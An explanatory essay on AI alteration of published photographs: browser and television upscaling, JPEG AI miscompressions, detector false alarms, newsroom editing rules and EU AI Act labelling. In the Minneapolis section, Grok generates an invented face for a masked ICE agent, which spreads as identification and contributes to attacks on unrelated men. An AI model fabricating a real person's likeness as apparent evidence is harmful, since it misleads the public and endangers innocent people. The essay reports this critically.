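Tubefilter notes that YouTube routinely compresses videos and makes copies at different resolutions. A notice about those changes would be useless, but Shull said he knew what YouTube's normal compression looked like and that this was very different. A platform could reserve the notice for edits that visibly alter a face, an object or lettering at the picture's normal viewing size.

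The platform could also show the uploader the edited version before publishing it. She could then reject the edit, or accept it and reword her label to match. If the platform published the edit against her wishes, she might want her name taken off it.

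## Photographs altered on the reader's own device

Browsers and televisions alter pictures after publication, so the uploader can't reject the edit, and two readers of the same page may see different versions. The best-documented products enlarge or sharpen images. Some also add estimated details that the camera didn't record.

### What browsers, televisions and headsets change

Edge's picture-sharpening feature, since removed, shows how a browser can edit photographs, though much of the work happened outside the reader's device. When ericlaw inspected the browser's traffic, he saw it send requests to a Microsoft cloud service, which returned an altered copy of each picture. According to Microsoft's *Turing Image Super Resolution*, the company kept copies on its delivery network so that its model didn't have to process the same picture repeatedly.

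Edge partly disclosed the edit through an "HD" icon in the toolbar beside the page's address. Clicking it opened a slider for comparing the original with the enhanced picture, according to Prajwal Desai's guide to the feature. Without the icon, readers could easily have missed the change, since Microsoft advised people trying the feature to pay close attention to the images. Some mistakes were obvious, such as the pink fuzz that ericlaw sometimes found on screenshots and the green tint on one picture. A reader would probably blame the software for those, but not for a neatly drawn letter that was wrong.

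The chip company NVIDIA offers a video upscaler that works in Chrome and Edge. It is off by default, as Android Authority notes, and users switch it on in their graphics card settings. An NVIDIA app shows in real time whether the upscaler is active. Microsoft (2023) added a similar feature to Edge for videos of 480p or lower, with a switch in the browser's settings, though the switch seems to have disappeared in 2025.

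Televisions give viewers less choice. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, four times as many as a high-definition picture, so the set has to fill in the rest. SamMobile (2024), a news site about Samsung products, reports that viewers can't switch upscaling off by hand on Samsung's sets or other brands', and that it stops only in special cases, such as when they connect a PC or turn on Game Mode. Samsung advertises AI upscaling on its current sets and mentions the same two exceptions. A news photograph in a broadcast is therefore upscaled along with the rest of the programme.

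Apple's Vision Pro headset goes furthest. Its Safari browser can turn a large photo on a web page into a "spatial scene" that the reader can lean into and look around. Apple uses generative AI for this, in effect guessing at details the camera missed, according to Road to VR's *Spatial Photos on Vision Pro Are Getting a Volumetric Upgrade*. If a reader leans sideways to look behind a lamppost in the flood photograph, the model has to fill in what appears there. The reader chooses whether to turn on spatial browsing and can return to the flat photo with one tap. Spatial browsing also hides "distractions" on the page. A photo credit should stay visible, but Apple's guide doesn't define "distractions".

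| Software | What it does to pictures | Default | How a reader can tell | Way back to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge image enhancement (withdrawn) | Sharpens photographs and adjusts colour and lighting | On, for people who had the feature | "HD" icon in the toolbar | Slider |
| NVIDIA video upscaling | Enlarges and sharpens video in a browser | Off | Status in a separate app | Switch it off |
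| Samsung television upscaling | Enlarges everything to fill the screen | On, with no manual switch | Product description | Only through a PC connection or Game Mode |
| Safari spatial scenes | Generates views from new angles | Off until the reader turns on spatial browsing | The picture gains depth | One tap |

### From 72 pixels to 1,152

Upscaling adds pixels that were not in the original photograph, so it is less harmless than it sounds. Suppose the blurred number plate from the six sample edits is 12 pixels wide and 6 high in the original, or 72 pixels in total. Enlarging it four times in each direction gives 48 by 24, or 1,152 pixels. Even if the software keeps all 72 original values, it has to supply the other 1,080, nearly 94% of the plate.

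The conventional method, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel from the ones around it. The plate gets bigger but stays blurred, and the reader can see that it is illegible.

The 72 pixels don't contain enough information to identify the characters on the plate. Suppose each pixel is the average brightness of a block of 4 by 4 pixels that a better camera would have recorded. That gives 72 known averages for 1,152 unknown values, so 1,080 of the unknowns are free to vary. A block with a black left half and a white right half has the same average as one with a black top and a white bottom, so both would appear as the same grey pixel. If the plate has seven characters, each is less than two pixels wide, and an 8 may look almost the same as a B.

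An AI upscaler chooses between such possibilities using what it learned from other pictures. To train the model in Edge, Microsoft's engineers shrank sharp photographs and had the model recover the originals. They later added random blur, noise and compression to the small versions so that the model would work on poor-quality pictures from the web.

The way engineers score the model during training affects whether its mistakes look like mistakes. Suppose one of the new pixels should be black (0) if the character is an 8 and white (1) if it is a B, and the two are equally likely. If the model outputs a brightness *p*, its expected squared error is

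½*p*² + ½(1 − *p*)²

This error is 0.25 for a medium grey (*p* = 0.5) but 0.5 for pure black or pure white. A model trained only to minimise it therefore produces grey, and the character stays blurry. Microsoft found that scoring pixels alone didn't give the results people liked best. It added a score for how similar two pictures look to a person, and another from an adversarial network, a second model that learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. A crisp 8 or B looks much more like a real photograph than a grey smudge, so this training favours crisp characters, even though half of them would be wrong in this example.

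Microsoft also judged its progress by people's preferences. In Bing Maps, users who saw aerial pictures side by side preferred the enhanced ones 98% of the time. That is good evidence that the enhanced pictures looked better, but people who have never seen the real plate can't penalise a model for getting it wrong.

NVIDIA's method is interesting because it keeps the guesswork separate, at least briefly. NVIDIA's *Pixel Perfect* explains that its network predicts a "residual image", which the software lays over an ordinary enlargement:

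displayed frame = conventional enlargement + predicted residual

The residual also includes repairs to compression damage, so a large value doesn't prove that the network invented something. Still, the software could use the residual to show viewers where the prediction changed the picture most.

### Formats that need a neural network to open them

An image format can build this kind of prediction into the file. Ordinary JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern. If it rounds too heavily, the reader sees squares and smears.

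JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, uses a neural network to convert a picture's pixel values into a different set of numbers, then rounds and stores them. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from these numbers on the reader's device. The decoder was trained on other pictures, so it can replace details lost in rounding with plausible ones.

Readers cannot switch this off, because the file contains no ordinary picture to show instead. According to JPEG, the committee behind the format, the standard has three decoders, from simple to complex, so that devices can trade quality for speed. Two readers could therefore open identical files, with identical hashes, and see slightly different pictures.

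An older research system called HiFiC provides a clear example of a detail that is sharp but wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) used it to shrink a picture from 4.1 MB to 159 kB. A number in the background changed from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664 but remained perfectly readable, and Google's text recognition software also read the wrong number. In an ordinary JPEG of the same file size, the digits were too damaged for anyone to trust.

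The researchers call such errors miscompressions. They inspected 552 pictures, using five neural compression systems, and found errors with all five. A braking car lost its brake lights, a church tower lost its cross, and the people in a park vanished. Arrows on a traffic light became plain round lights, which mean something different to a driver. The researchers were looking for examples and did not measure how common the errors were, and some pictures had none. Photographs of one large object against a plain background were less vulnerable.

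Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts*, compressed about 350,000 photographs with a conventional method and with versions of JPEG AI that predate the final standard. They used software to find places where JPEG AI did worse, then asked people online to check them. The checkers confirmed 46,440 faults, 26,963 of them in text. About 60% of the faults came from the lowest of five quality settings, and 3% from the two highest.

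Lettering is evidently a weak point, which is a problem for number plates and street signs. But a fault counted as confirmed if even one of three checkers voted for it, and for text they judged only which version was more distorted. Illegible text would therefore count as much as text that had changed into something else, though only changed text is likely to mislead a reader.

Neural compression can also affect some people more than others. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) compared nine models and found that as files got very small, the skin in African faces gradually became lighter, while faces from other racial groups changed less.

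### When a detector mistakes compression for AI generation

The decoder for the JPEG AI file format and the last stage of an image generator both build a full-sized picture from a compact set of numbers, and they leave similar traces in the pixels. A platform that uses an AI-image detector to choose its labels could therefore put an AI label on a camera photograph because it was saved as JPEG AI.

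Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (*Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, 2024) tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on camera photographs and AI-generated pictures, before and after compressing the images with JPEG AI's reference software. At 0.12 bits per pixel, which would reduce a 12-megapixel photograph to about 180 kB, four of the detectors flagged at least 96% of the camera photographs as AI-generated, up from between 0 and 16% before compression. At 1 bit per pixel, or about 1.5 MB for the same photograph, one of the four still flagged 97%, while another flagged almost none.

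Ordinary JPEG mostly had the opposite effect. False alarms generally stayed level or fell, but most of the detectors missed more of the AI-generated pictures.

The researchers then retrained one detector with JPEG AI pictures making up a fifth of its training data. Its false alarm rate at 0.12 bits per pixel fell from 96% to 65%, which is still far too high for labelling. At 1 bit per pixel it fell from 32% to 16%, which had been the detector's rate for uncompressed photographs before the retraining.

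They also tried three programs that look for areas pasted in from another picture. At the strongest compression, the programs missed parts of the pasted areas and marked untouched areas as suspicious. The F1 score of one program, TruFor, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. With the heaviest ordinary JPEG compression in the study, its score was 0.58.

A more promising approach relies on rounding. A JPEG AI encoder rounds its numbers before storing them, while an image generator normally doesn't. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, put pictures through an AI encoder and compared the resulting numbers with rounded copies. A simple classifier could then distinguish JPEG AI photographs from AI-generated pictures with 92% to 98.5% accuracy, depending on the compression. It was less accurate with some image generators that weren't in its training data, and only 54%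 accurate with one of them, Glide, which is little better than guessing.

Even a perfect version would show only that a photograph had been through JPEG AI, not whether the decoder had changed a 6 to a 5.

### The verified file and the displayed picture

In the flood example, each step can work as designed and the reader can still get a misleading page:

1. The news site sends the photograph as a signed file, with "taken by a human" in the text of the page.
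2. The browser hashes the file and compares the result with the signed record. They match.
3. The browser decodes the file into pixels and resizes them to fit the window.
4. An AI model sharpens those pixels and redraws the shop front.
5. The browser displays the result above the label, perhaps with a tick to show that the check succeeded.

The browser has checked a hash of the photograph's file, but the reader sees the image after it has been decoded, resized and then edited by AI, and nobody has signed that edited version.

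Checking the signature on the reader's own device is practical. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that checks a 12-megapixel picture in under half a second and shows a green light if the record is valid and comes from a trusted signer. The light is accurate for the file, but if a browser showed it beside the redrawn shop front, the reader would naturally think it covered the shop front as well.

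The better solution is for the browser to keep track of its own edits, since it is the only program with access to the verified file, the label and the changes made in between. Hashing the pixels on the screen wouldn't help, because resizing a photograph changes them, so nearly every picture would fail.

Whether a browser checks a photograph before or after enhancing it also matters. Edge received its enhanced pictures as separate images from a server. If a browser checked the enhanced image instead of the site's file, it would probably find no valid record, and might then remove a label that was true of the photograph the site had sent.

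### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to word the label so that it clearly refers to the original. "The publisher's original was taken by a human" stays true whatever the browser does, and a tick could be labelled "original file verified". This works even when nobody can know about the edit in advance, as when a streaming app's developers can't know what a television will do to the app's pictures. But a reader who sees the word "original" may not realise that she is looking at an altered version.

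A notice would tell her that the picture was altered on her own device. Edge's "HD" icon partly did this, but it was in the toolbar, away from the picture, and "HD" suggests good quality. Hofer and Böhme suggest recording neural compression in a picture's metadata for professionals, and using captions, visible watermarks or icons to warn everyone else about possible errors. For the flood photograph, a useful notice would be "Your browser sharpened this picture with AI. Small details may be wrong." This is less precise than naming the shop front, but an upscaler may be unable to identify which details it got wrong.

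Edge's slider and the tap in Safari go further by letting readers see the original. A reader can quickly check the shop front and find the smear, but she will do so only if she already doubts the picture. This remedy also fails for JPEG AI, because the reader's device never had the uncompressed picture. The publisher would have to keep a conventional copy and link to it.

Finally, the browser could leave labelled pictures alone. Television makers already do something like this for films. The director Rian Johnson complained in 2019 that many sets came with motion smoothing and other processing switched on, according to The Film Foundation's *Martin Scorsese, Christopher Nolan Among Directors Launching "Filmmaker Mode" TV Setting*. The UHD Alliance, a group of film studios and electronics companies, consulted more than 400 filmmakers and introduced a picture setting called Filmmaker Mode.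 In this mode, a set must turn off motion smoothing, sharpening, noise reduction and all other "enhancement", according to Tom's Guide's *What is Filmmaker Mode?*

Viewers can turn on Filmmaker Mode with a button, or data in the film can trigger it, as Fortune (2019) reported. Amazon's Prime Video content, for example, carries a signal that switches some LG sets to the mode. *Ultra High-Definition Alliance (UHDA) Progress Report* (2024) describes the aim as delivering content without any alterations by the display. An HD film on a 4K screen can't literally meet that aim because it has to be enlarged, but conventional interpolation can enlarge it without inventing anything.

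A browser could treat a signed camera record as the same kind of signal. It couldn't rely on "taken by a human" in a caption, which is ordinary text, so publishers would need to add a tag that software can read. The main objection is that many genuine photographs have no signed record or tag. The browser would keep redrawing those, making the pictures with the least evidence behind them even less reliable.

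The best default is probably to resize photographs conventionally and add predicted detail only when the reader asks for it. If she does, the browser should show a notice on the picture and a way back to the original. This also protects unlabelled photographs, and the publisher's label can stay as written. With JPEG AI, the publisher should open the compressed version before publication, preferably with all three decoders, and read any small lettering.

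### Edits that the reader chose

Whether a reader needs a notice depends partly on who chose the edit. A tourist who asks her browser to translate a street sign knows that the new lettering isn't in the photograph. A viewer whose television upscales everything didn't choose the edit, so the manufacturer has more responsibility to tell him about it.

But choosing a feature doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does. Someone who ticks a box for sharper pictures hasn't agreed to an invented shop front, and may have forgotten the box a month later. The person looking at the picture may also not be the one who chose the setting, as when a parent sets up a filter that covers naked bodies in the pictures a child sees. A grey box over the body is obviously an edit and needs little explanation. A model that painted clothes on the body would mislead the child about what the person was wearing, so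 its edits would need a notice every time.

Accessibility is the best argument against an absolute rule that labelled pictures must stay untouched. A reader with poor eyesight may need every photograph enlarged, with stronger contrast, and a publisher's label shouldn't prevent that. Conventional magnification and contrast adjustment don't invent details, so they shouldn't affect the label. AI sharpening is riskier for her than for most readers, because she has more reason to use it but may find it harder to spot a mistake by moving a slider between the original and sharpened versions. Her software should be able to read the notice aloud and should offer plain magnification as an alternative.

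### Sharing a screenshot

An altered picture that stays on one reader's screen can mislead only the people looking at that screen. But if the reader sends a screenshot to a friend, the friend gets the redrawn shop front without the signed record. Loth and colleagues list screen capture as an open problem for this reason. Their app would show an orange light for the screenshot, meaning that it found no record, just as it does for many ordinary photographs.

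If the reader's screenshot includes the caption, "taken by a human" becomes part of the same image as the invented shop front. If she crops the screenshot to the picture and its caption, she cuts out any icon in the browser's toolbar. Her friend can't use a slider or tap to see the original. If the maker switched the edit on, she may not know that there is anything to warn him about.

If she had saved the picture from the page instead, she would normally have got the site's own file, because editing a picture as it is displayed doesn't change the file. When a reader copies or captures a picture that the browser has enhanced, the browser could offer her the original to share, with the signature intact. For readers who want the enhanced version, or who use a screenshot tool that the browser doesn't control, the notice should be inside the picture's frame, where a screenshot will include it.

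## AI edits in news photographs: what newsrooms and contests allow

A screenshot with an invented detail is most dangerous when people take it as evidence of a news event. News organisations had rules about altered photographs decades before AI could make the changes. Most forbid photographers to add or remove anything in a picture, even if the caption discloses the change.

### Rules from before AI

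In 1990 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, issued a policy memo, published in Nieman Reports, on photo-editing software. Staff could crop a picture, adjust its tones, and lighten or darken parts of it, as printers had long done in the darkroom. They could never change its content, and they had to disclose any abnormal colours in the caption.

In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired Brian Walski, who was covering the war in Iraq, for combining two pictures into one, as Booraem (2005) recounts in a thesis on photojournalism. He used no AI, and a "taken by a human" label would have been true of every part of the composite, even though the composite showed a moment that never happened.

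Booraem also describes a photographer named Schneider, who lost awards after darkening parts of his pictures. He had used a traditional technique and pasted nothing in, but in some pictures the darkening hid the background.

Campbell (2014), in *Integrity of the Image*, found what amounted to a global consensus among media organisations on altering news pictures. They always rejected adding or removing content. They accepted "minor" adjustments and rejected "excessive" ones, which leaves a lot to each editor's judgment.

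### What the current rules allow

The Associated Press' *Telling the Story* accepts minor adjustments that are "minimally necessary for clear and accurate reproduction". Photographers may not blur a background or darken it until it disappears. The wording has barely changed since Poynter, a journalism institute, published it in July 2011.

AP's 2023 rules on generative AI barred staff from using it "to add or subtract any elements" of photos, video or audio (Barrett, *Standards around generative AI*). AP had revised its AI guidelines by July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use AI for tasks such as translation, transcription and headlines if a journalist reviews the results. That summary doesn't cover photographs, so it's unclear whether the 2023 ban still has the same wording.

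World Press Photo, which runs an annual photojournalism contest, has more detailed rules. For the 2026 contest, its *What counts as manipulation* names individual AI tools and explains who decides doubtful cases.

| Edit | Associated Press | World Press Photo, 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Yes | Yes, to remove extraneous details |
| Toning and colour | Yes, unless it substantially alters the original scene | Yes, unless the hues change significantly or the change hides something |
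| Removing sensor dust | Yes | Yes |
| Noise reduction | Not mentioned for photographs | Within limits that the organisers and jury set |
| AI upscaling | Not mentioned | No |
| Generative fill | No, under the 2023 AI rules | No, with automatic disqualification |

AP's rules for sound allow noise reduction, as long as it doesn't hide or alter the content. Its photo rules don't mention noise reduction, so a photographer with a grainy picture would have to ask a senior photo editor, as AP advises in doubtful cases. They don't mention AI upscaling either, but they forbid altering any element except in the ways they list, and an upscaler that fills in a number plate by guesswork surely alters it.

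World Press Photo bans all AI enlarging tools, including Adobe's Super Resolution, because they "introduce new information". It allows AI noise reduction only if the software adds no new information and removes nothing the camera captured. This standard comes close to requiring that the detail still depend on the scene, although the jury may struggle to tell when a noise filter has added false texture.

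The contest also restricts which tools entrants may use, even for edits it allows. An entrant may remove sensor dust, but doing so with generative fill would disqualify the photograph. The contest forbids other repairs, such as removing reflected spots of light, with any tool. The Fstoppers photographer who erased a small highlight with AI would therefore have broken the rules even with the clone tool.

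According to Dewis's *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, phone photographs are eligible only if the entrant took them in standard mode. Using portrait mode or HDR, which balances bright and dark areas, disqualifies an entry. However, many phones merge several exposures even in standard mode.

Other organisations have more general rules. Update or Die's *How news agencies decide if a photo is 'overly edited'* (2024) reports that the French agency AFP forbids staging, manipulation or editing that gives a false picture of events. In an older statement, reproduced in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, the US National Press Photographers Association condemns altering a photograph's content in a way that "deceives the public". Because these rules are about the effect on readers, they would cover a misleading edit even if it was made with a tool nobody had thought to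 list. But they leave more room for self-deception than a ban on generative fill, because photographers have to judge whether their own edits mislead.

Getty lets photographers remove red-eye, the glow that a flash can produce in people's pupils, but AP doesn't. Removing it arguably makes the picture more accurate, since the person's eyes weren't red, but it also means retouching a face. AP allows photographers to remove dust, another fault of the equipment, so its rule can't simply be to preserve whatever the camera recorded.

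### The "unmasked" agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him, and within hours a picture of a bare-faced man in the agent's uniform was circulating. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that the picture appeared to come from Grok.

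The software couldn't have uncovered the agent's face, because he kept it covered in the bystander's video whose frames PolitiFact identified as the source of the fake pictures. One version showed him pointing, while others showed him smiling or holding his phone in both hands. The smile couldn't have come from the video. Gizmodo thought the pictures were about as useful for identifying him as a random photo from the internet.

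In the flood example, the camera had at least recorded a smear where the shop front was redrawn. Here, the mask hid the agent's chin and mouth from the camera, so Grok could have drawn the same ones on any agent wearing that mask. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced picture may be clear but "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

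The picture spread with the name Steve Grove, but NPR couldn't establish where the name came from. People directed their anger at at least two men with similar names, neither of whom had any connection with the shooting. One was Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He pointed out that he didn't live in Minnesota or work for ICE. The other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign.

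NPR, the Star Tribune and others identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. His face didn't match the AI picture, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*. It's hard to know how much the picture contributed to the attacks on the two men, since the false name might have spread without it. But a clear face probably made the false identification more convincing than a name alone.

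NPR published the fake beside the original frame. In the caption, it identified the picture with the mask as a still from an eyewitness video, said users had made the other with Grok, and added that AI cannot "unmask" people. NPR explained in the article that it was showing both to demonstrate how people use AI to manipulate evidence. Adam Rose of Starling Lab, writing for Poynter (2026), noted that NPR had also labelled the fabricated part of the picture.

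NPR's label made clear that the agent was real but his face was not. This was important because everything except the face came from real footage, and a plain AI label might have made readers doubt that the agent had been there at all.

Publishing the picture did show the false face to more people. NPR could have described it in words instead, but readers who had already seen it on X might not have realised that the warning was about the same picture. AP's 2023 rules allowed a similar exception for an AI illustration that was the subject of a news story, if the caption clearly labelled it.

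### Altered pictures of later events

Federal agents killed another person, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis later that month. An AI-generated picture of the scene spread on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. PolitiFact found that it resembled real footage and that someone might have made it by asking an AI tool to "enhance" a screenshot. Videos from several angles show Pretti holding a phone, not his handgun, before agents tackled him. Even a small invented detail in what he was holding could have changed what people believed about the killing.

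People who enhance such a screenshot may honestly be trying to see more clearly. That motive can't excuse a picture the White House shared in January of a protester under arrest in Minneapolis. Someone had added tears to her face and darkened her skin. By the time several news outlets exposed the changes, millions of people had seen the picture on X, according to Poynter. Either change would have broken World Press Photo's rules, whether or not it was made with AI.

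Police have also passed on AI-altered pictures. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, a sheriff's office in Utah posted what it called a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later admitted that AI seemed to have altered the picture and might have distorted his glasses and the design on his shirt, details that a witness might recognise. When The Washington Post showed an altered picture of the suspect, it clearly marked the manipulation.

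A newsroom's ban on manipulating photographs binds only its own staff, so editors have to verify pictures from outside. The public editor of the Toronto Star made this point about handouts and photographs from social media. In March 2024, several news agencies withdrew a photograph released by the British royal family because its editing didn't meet the agencies' standards, although this didn't mean that AI had made it. Other people already had copies by then.

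People can mistake real images for AI fakes, as well as fakes for real images. Many commenters insisted that a real video of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal agents was AI. Journalists also hesitated over a photograph that Donald Trump posted of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, and the New York Times found that AI detectors helped little. Rose concludes that camera makers, platforms and browsers should focus on authenticating real pictures, since people can strip the labels from fake ones.

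### The photograph from the Enron era

In October 2026, Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at the Atlanta television station WANF, posted about his reporting on Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke 25 years earlier. The old photograph he used was blurry. According to FTVLive's *That Pesky AI Label* (2026), he apparently used AI to improve it, and a "Made with AI" notice appeared under the post. Keefe quickly deleted the post and reposted it with the blurry version.

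If FTVLive, a site about television news, is right about the AI, the notice was accurate in that AI had altered the picture. But a reader could easily have concluded that the scene was invented, as with the Afghanistan picture on Facebook. That is more awkward for a reporter, whose job depends on people believing him.

The case also shows why "it really happened" is only a partial defence. Enron did collapse and Keefe did report on it, but a sharpened face or document in the picture might still be wrong. This would hardly matter if the picture only illustrated an anecdote, but it would matter a great deal if someone used it to establish who had attended a meeting.

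Posting the blurry photograph was the safest option, and AP's rules would probably have required it. Keefe could also have kept the sharper one, ideally next to the original, with a caption such as "Photograph from my Enron reporting, sharpened with AI" to explain the platform's notice. But he had little reason to do so, because the blur did no harm and even suited a picture of that age.

### Why newsrooms forbid edits that they could disclose

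A newspaper wouldn't accept a photograph with the caption "AI removed a bystander from this photograph". This may seem strange, because a newsroom could in principle allow any edit that the caption described, and a caption like this could make the hotel photograph with the invented beach honest.

The main advantage of a ban is that readers don't have to check anything. They assume that nobody has added or removed people in a news photograph, and the ban makes that assumption true as long as photographers obey it. A caption disclosing an alteration works only for people who read it, and is easily lost in a screenshot. If newspapers routinely published disclosed alterations, readers would also have to wonder whether any picture missing its caption had been altered.

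AP applies this reasoning even to graphics. Its designers may cut a person's head out of a photograph and put it beside a company logo, but the result must not look like a photograph, even if it is labeled as a composite.

Newsrooms do accept some interventions before a picture is taken, if they are disclosed. World Press Photo lets a photographer direct the subject of a portrait if the caption explains the directions, and sometimes accepts a re-enactment on similar terms. The camera still records what was in front of it, and the caption tells viewers how the scene came about. After an AI edit, even the photographer may not know exactly which details are false, so she can't write an adequate caption.

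A ban suits an assigned photographer because she knows the rule before she takes the picture and has agreed to follow it. Her editor can ask what she did and compare the published picture with the camera's file. A staff photographer who breaks the rule can be dismissed, as Walski was. At World Press Photo, forensic experts can email questions to entrants, who have 24 hours to reply. The organisers exclude entries with added or removed content, and the jury rules on excessive toning.

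The ban rules out some harmless repairs, and it depends on photographers knowing what their software does, which is why the New York Times told its freelancers to avoid the newest Photoshop. It also doesn't prevent every violation, since a newspaper may discover a composite only after printing it. The ban still seems justified for news, because a distracting spot of light in a picture does much less damage than a general doubt about whether the people in it were there.

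### Why the ban can't cover a reader's browser

Newsrooms and contests can't enforce these rules on software on a reader's device. The browser company hasn't agreed to the newsroom's rules, and the news site can't find out what the browser did to the flood photograph or compare the result with the camera's file. The photographer could follow every AP rule and still be credited for an image in which the browser has changed a shop front, an edit that would get her disqualified from World Press Photo's contest.

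Even if someone could enforce the ban, it would go too far. AP's photographers may not remove a background, but a reader with poor eyesight might want her browser to do so to help her make out a face. She isn't presenting the result as news. The newsroom's rule restricts what journalists may offer as evidence and gives them no authority over how people look at it.

That changes if she posts the result. The X users who asked Grok for a face were readers too, until they shared it as a picture of the agent. Nobody had agreed to a ban on AI edits and no editor would check the picture, so it needed a notice in the image itself.

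World Press Photo's rule against introducing new information could still help software makers decide which edits need a notice. By that standard, the face Grok generated needed a notice from the start, hours before NPR labelled it.

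## What the law counts as an AI alteration, and who may remove the label

Unlike a newsroom, a legislature can make a browser company follow its rules. The European Union, California, China and India now require some companies to mark pictures that AI generated or altered. Each has had to decide which edits are too small to count and who may remove a mark.

### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. It must put a machine-readable mark in the pictures its system generates or alters. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. If it makes a deepfake with the system, it must add a visible label. In the swimming pool example, iStock would be the provider of the editing tool and the hotel would be the deployer.

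Both duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU had postponed other parts of the Act in July, but the law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that Article 50 kept its date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking pictures, a deadline that has now passed, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Nobody has to label pictures made before August.

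The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. People who use AI privately are not deployers, even if they post a deepfake on social media, but a person who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. Someone in the EU who had asked Grok to "unmask" the agent in Minneapolis out of curiosity would have had no duty under the Act to label the face, but xAI would have had to mark it. When a newspaper's staff or freelancers use AI on its behalf, the newspaper is the deployer.

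A platform that only passes on other people's pictures is neither a provider nor a deployer. This wouldn't protect a company that did what Tinder and YouTube did, because those two ran the software that altered the pictures. Whether such a company had to mark the altered pictures would depend on how much the software changed them.

### Edits that need no mark in the EU

Providers don't have to mark "standard editing" or edits that don't substantially alter the picture or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. In both cases, the Commission asks whether the edit affects the content's "meaning, style or intent".

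The Commission's examples of exempt edits include noise reduction, sharpening, minor cropping and colour correction, and the removal of red-eye and dust spots. Dust removal is exempt even if the software uses a generative model to cover the dust. Adobe's compulsory record of such a repair therefore goes further than the EU requires.

Some of the other exemptions are surprising. Software may delete a background without marking the picture, although an Associated Press photographer who did so would break the agency's rules. It may also colour a black-and-white photograph. Black-and-white film records a coat's brightness but not whether it was red or green, so the colour that software adds often doesn't depend on the scene at all. The list also includes "edge image completion" and filling in pixels to fit a new shape of frame, so extending a photograph past its edges, as PetaPixel did with its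 picture of a temple, might need no mark.

The Commission requires a mark when software removes, replaces or inserts people or objects in a way that changes the picture's meaning. It also requires one when software substantially changes a face or alters someone's body shape or skin colour. Photos edited by Tinder's software may or may not need a mark, depending on the edit. Brightening a dark photo is exempt, but users complained that the software had lightened their skin and added teeth to closed mouths.

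Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists blurring faces and converting to black and white both as exempt edits and as edits that need a mark. The Commission's own text exempts them.

The hardest exemption to apply is "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity". An engineer could argue that it covers what the browser did to the shop front in the flood photograph, and the shop's owner could reply that the browser replaced her shop with a different one. I think the owner has the better argument, because the Commission limits the exemption to non-substantive edits, and a reader might use the picture to work out which shops had flooded. But the software can't determine whether a shop front matters to readers.

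### When an altered photograph is a deepfake

The visible label has a higher threshold. A deepfake must resemble existing people, objects, places or events and be a picture that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented shop on a real street would count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

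The rule applies even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. Paltering requires that intent, so the rule is easier to apply to an editor who honestly thought she was making a picture clearer. The Commission also rejects the average viewer as the standard. If children or people who know little about AI are likely to see the picture, the deployer has to consider whether it would fool them.

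Removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to create a deepfake, but the Commission warns that substantial background edits in journalistic pictures can affect whether people believe them. The designer's removal of a tree from the flood photograph falls between these two cases. She probably needs a label if the tree had fallen across the road, but probably not if it was only untidy.

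Advertisements get more freedom. A company may show a real car against an AI-generated landscape without a label, as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the car. That freedom wouldn't extend to the hotel's picture, because a beach beside the pool is part of what guests think they are paying for.

Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. If a picture is both creative and informative, the normal rule applies, so a news photographer couldn't avoid the label by calling her picture art.

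### The EU's "AI" icon

In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, a set of practical steps that companies can follow to show that they comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Orrick, companies that sign up must put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in pictures that will circulate online. The guidelines would accept one technique if it worked well enough, but using both is sensible because a platform that strips the metadata may leave the watermark in place.

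For deepfakes, the code provides an icon with the letters "AI", or allows an equivalent label. Either must be visible when people first see the picture. The code encourages, but doesn't require, a second layer where viewers can find out whether AI generated the picture or only modified it.

The icon therefore has the same weakness as Meta's "AI info". A publisher could comply with the law by using the icon alone, but adding a caption that names the change would inform readers much better.

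Meta's decision to move some labels into a menu also looks doubtful for deepfakes, because the European Commission doesn't accept a disclosure hidden under layers of menus. Professionals who post deepfakes may use a platform's labelling tool, but only if it produces a label that people will notice.

### Who may remove a mark in the EU

Article 50 doesn't forbid anyone to remove a mark, so a platform that strips metadata from every upload isn't breaking it. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms and broadcasters to preserve marks and labels, and suggests that deployers use contracts to require their distributors to display them.

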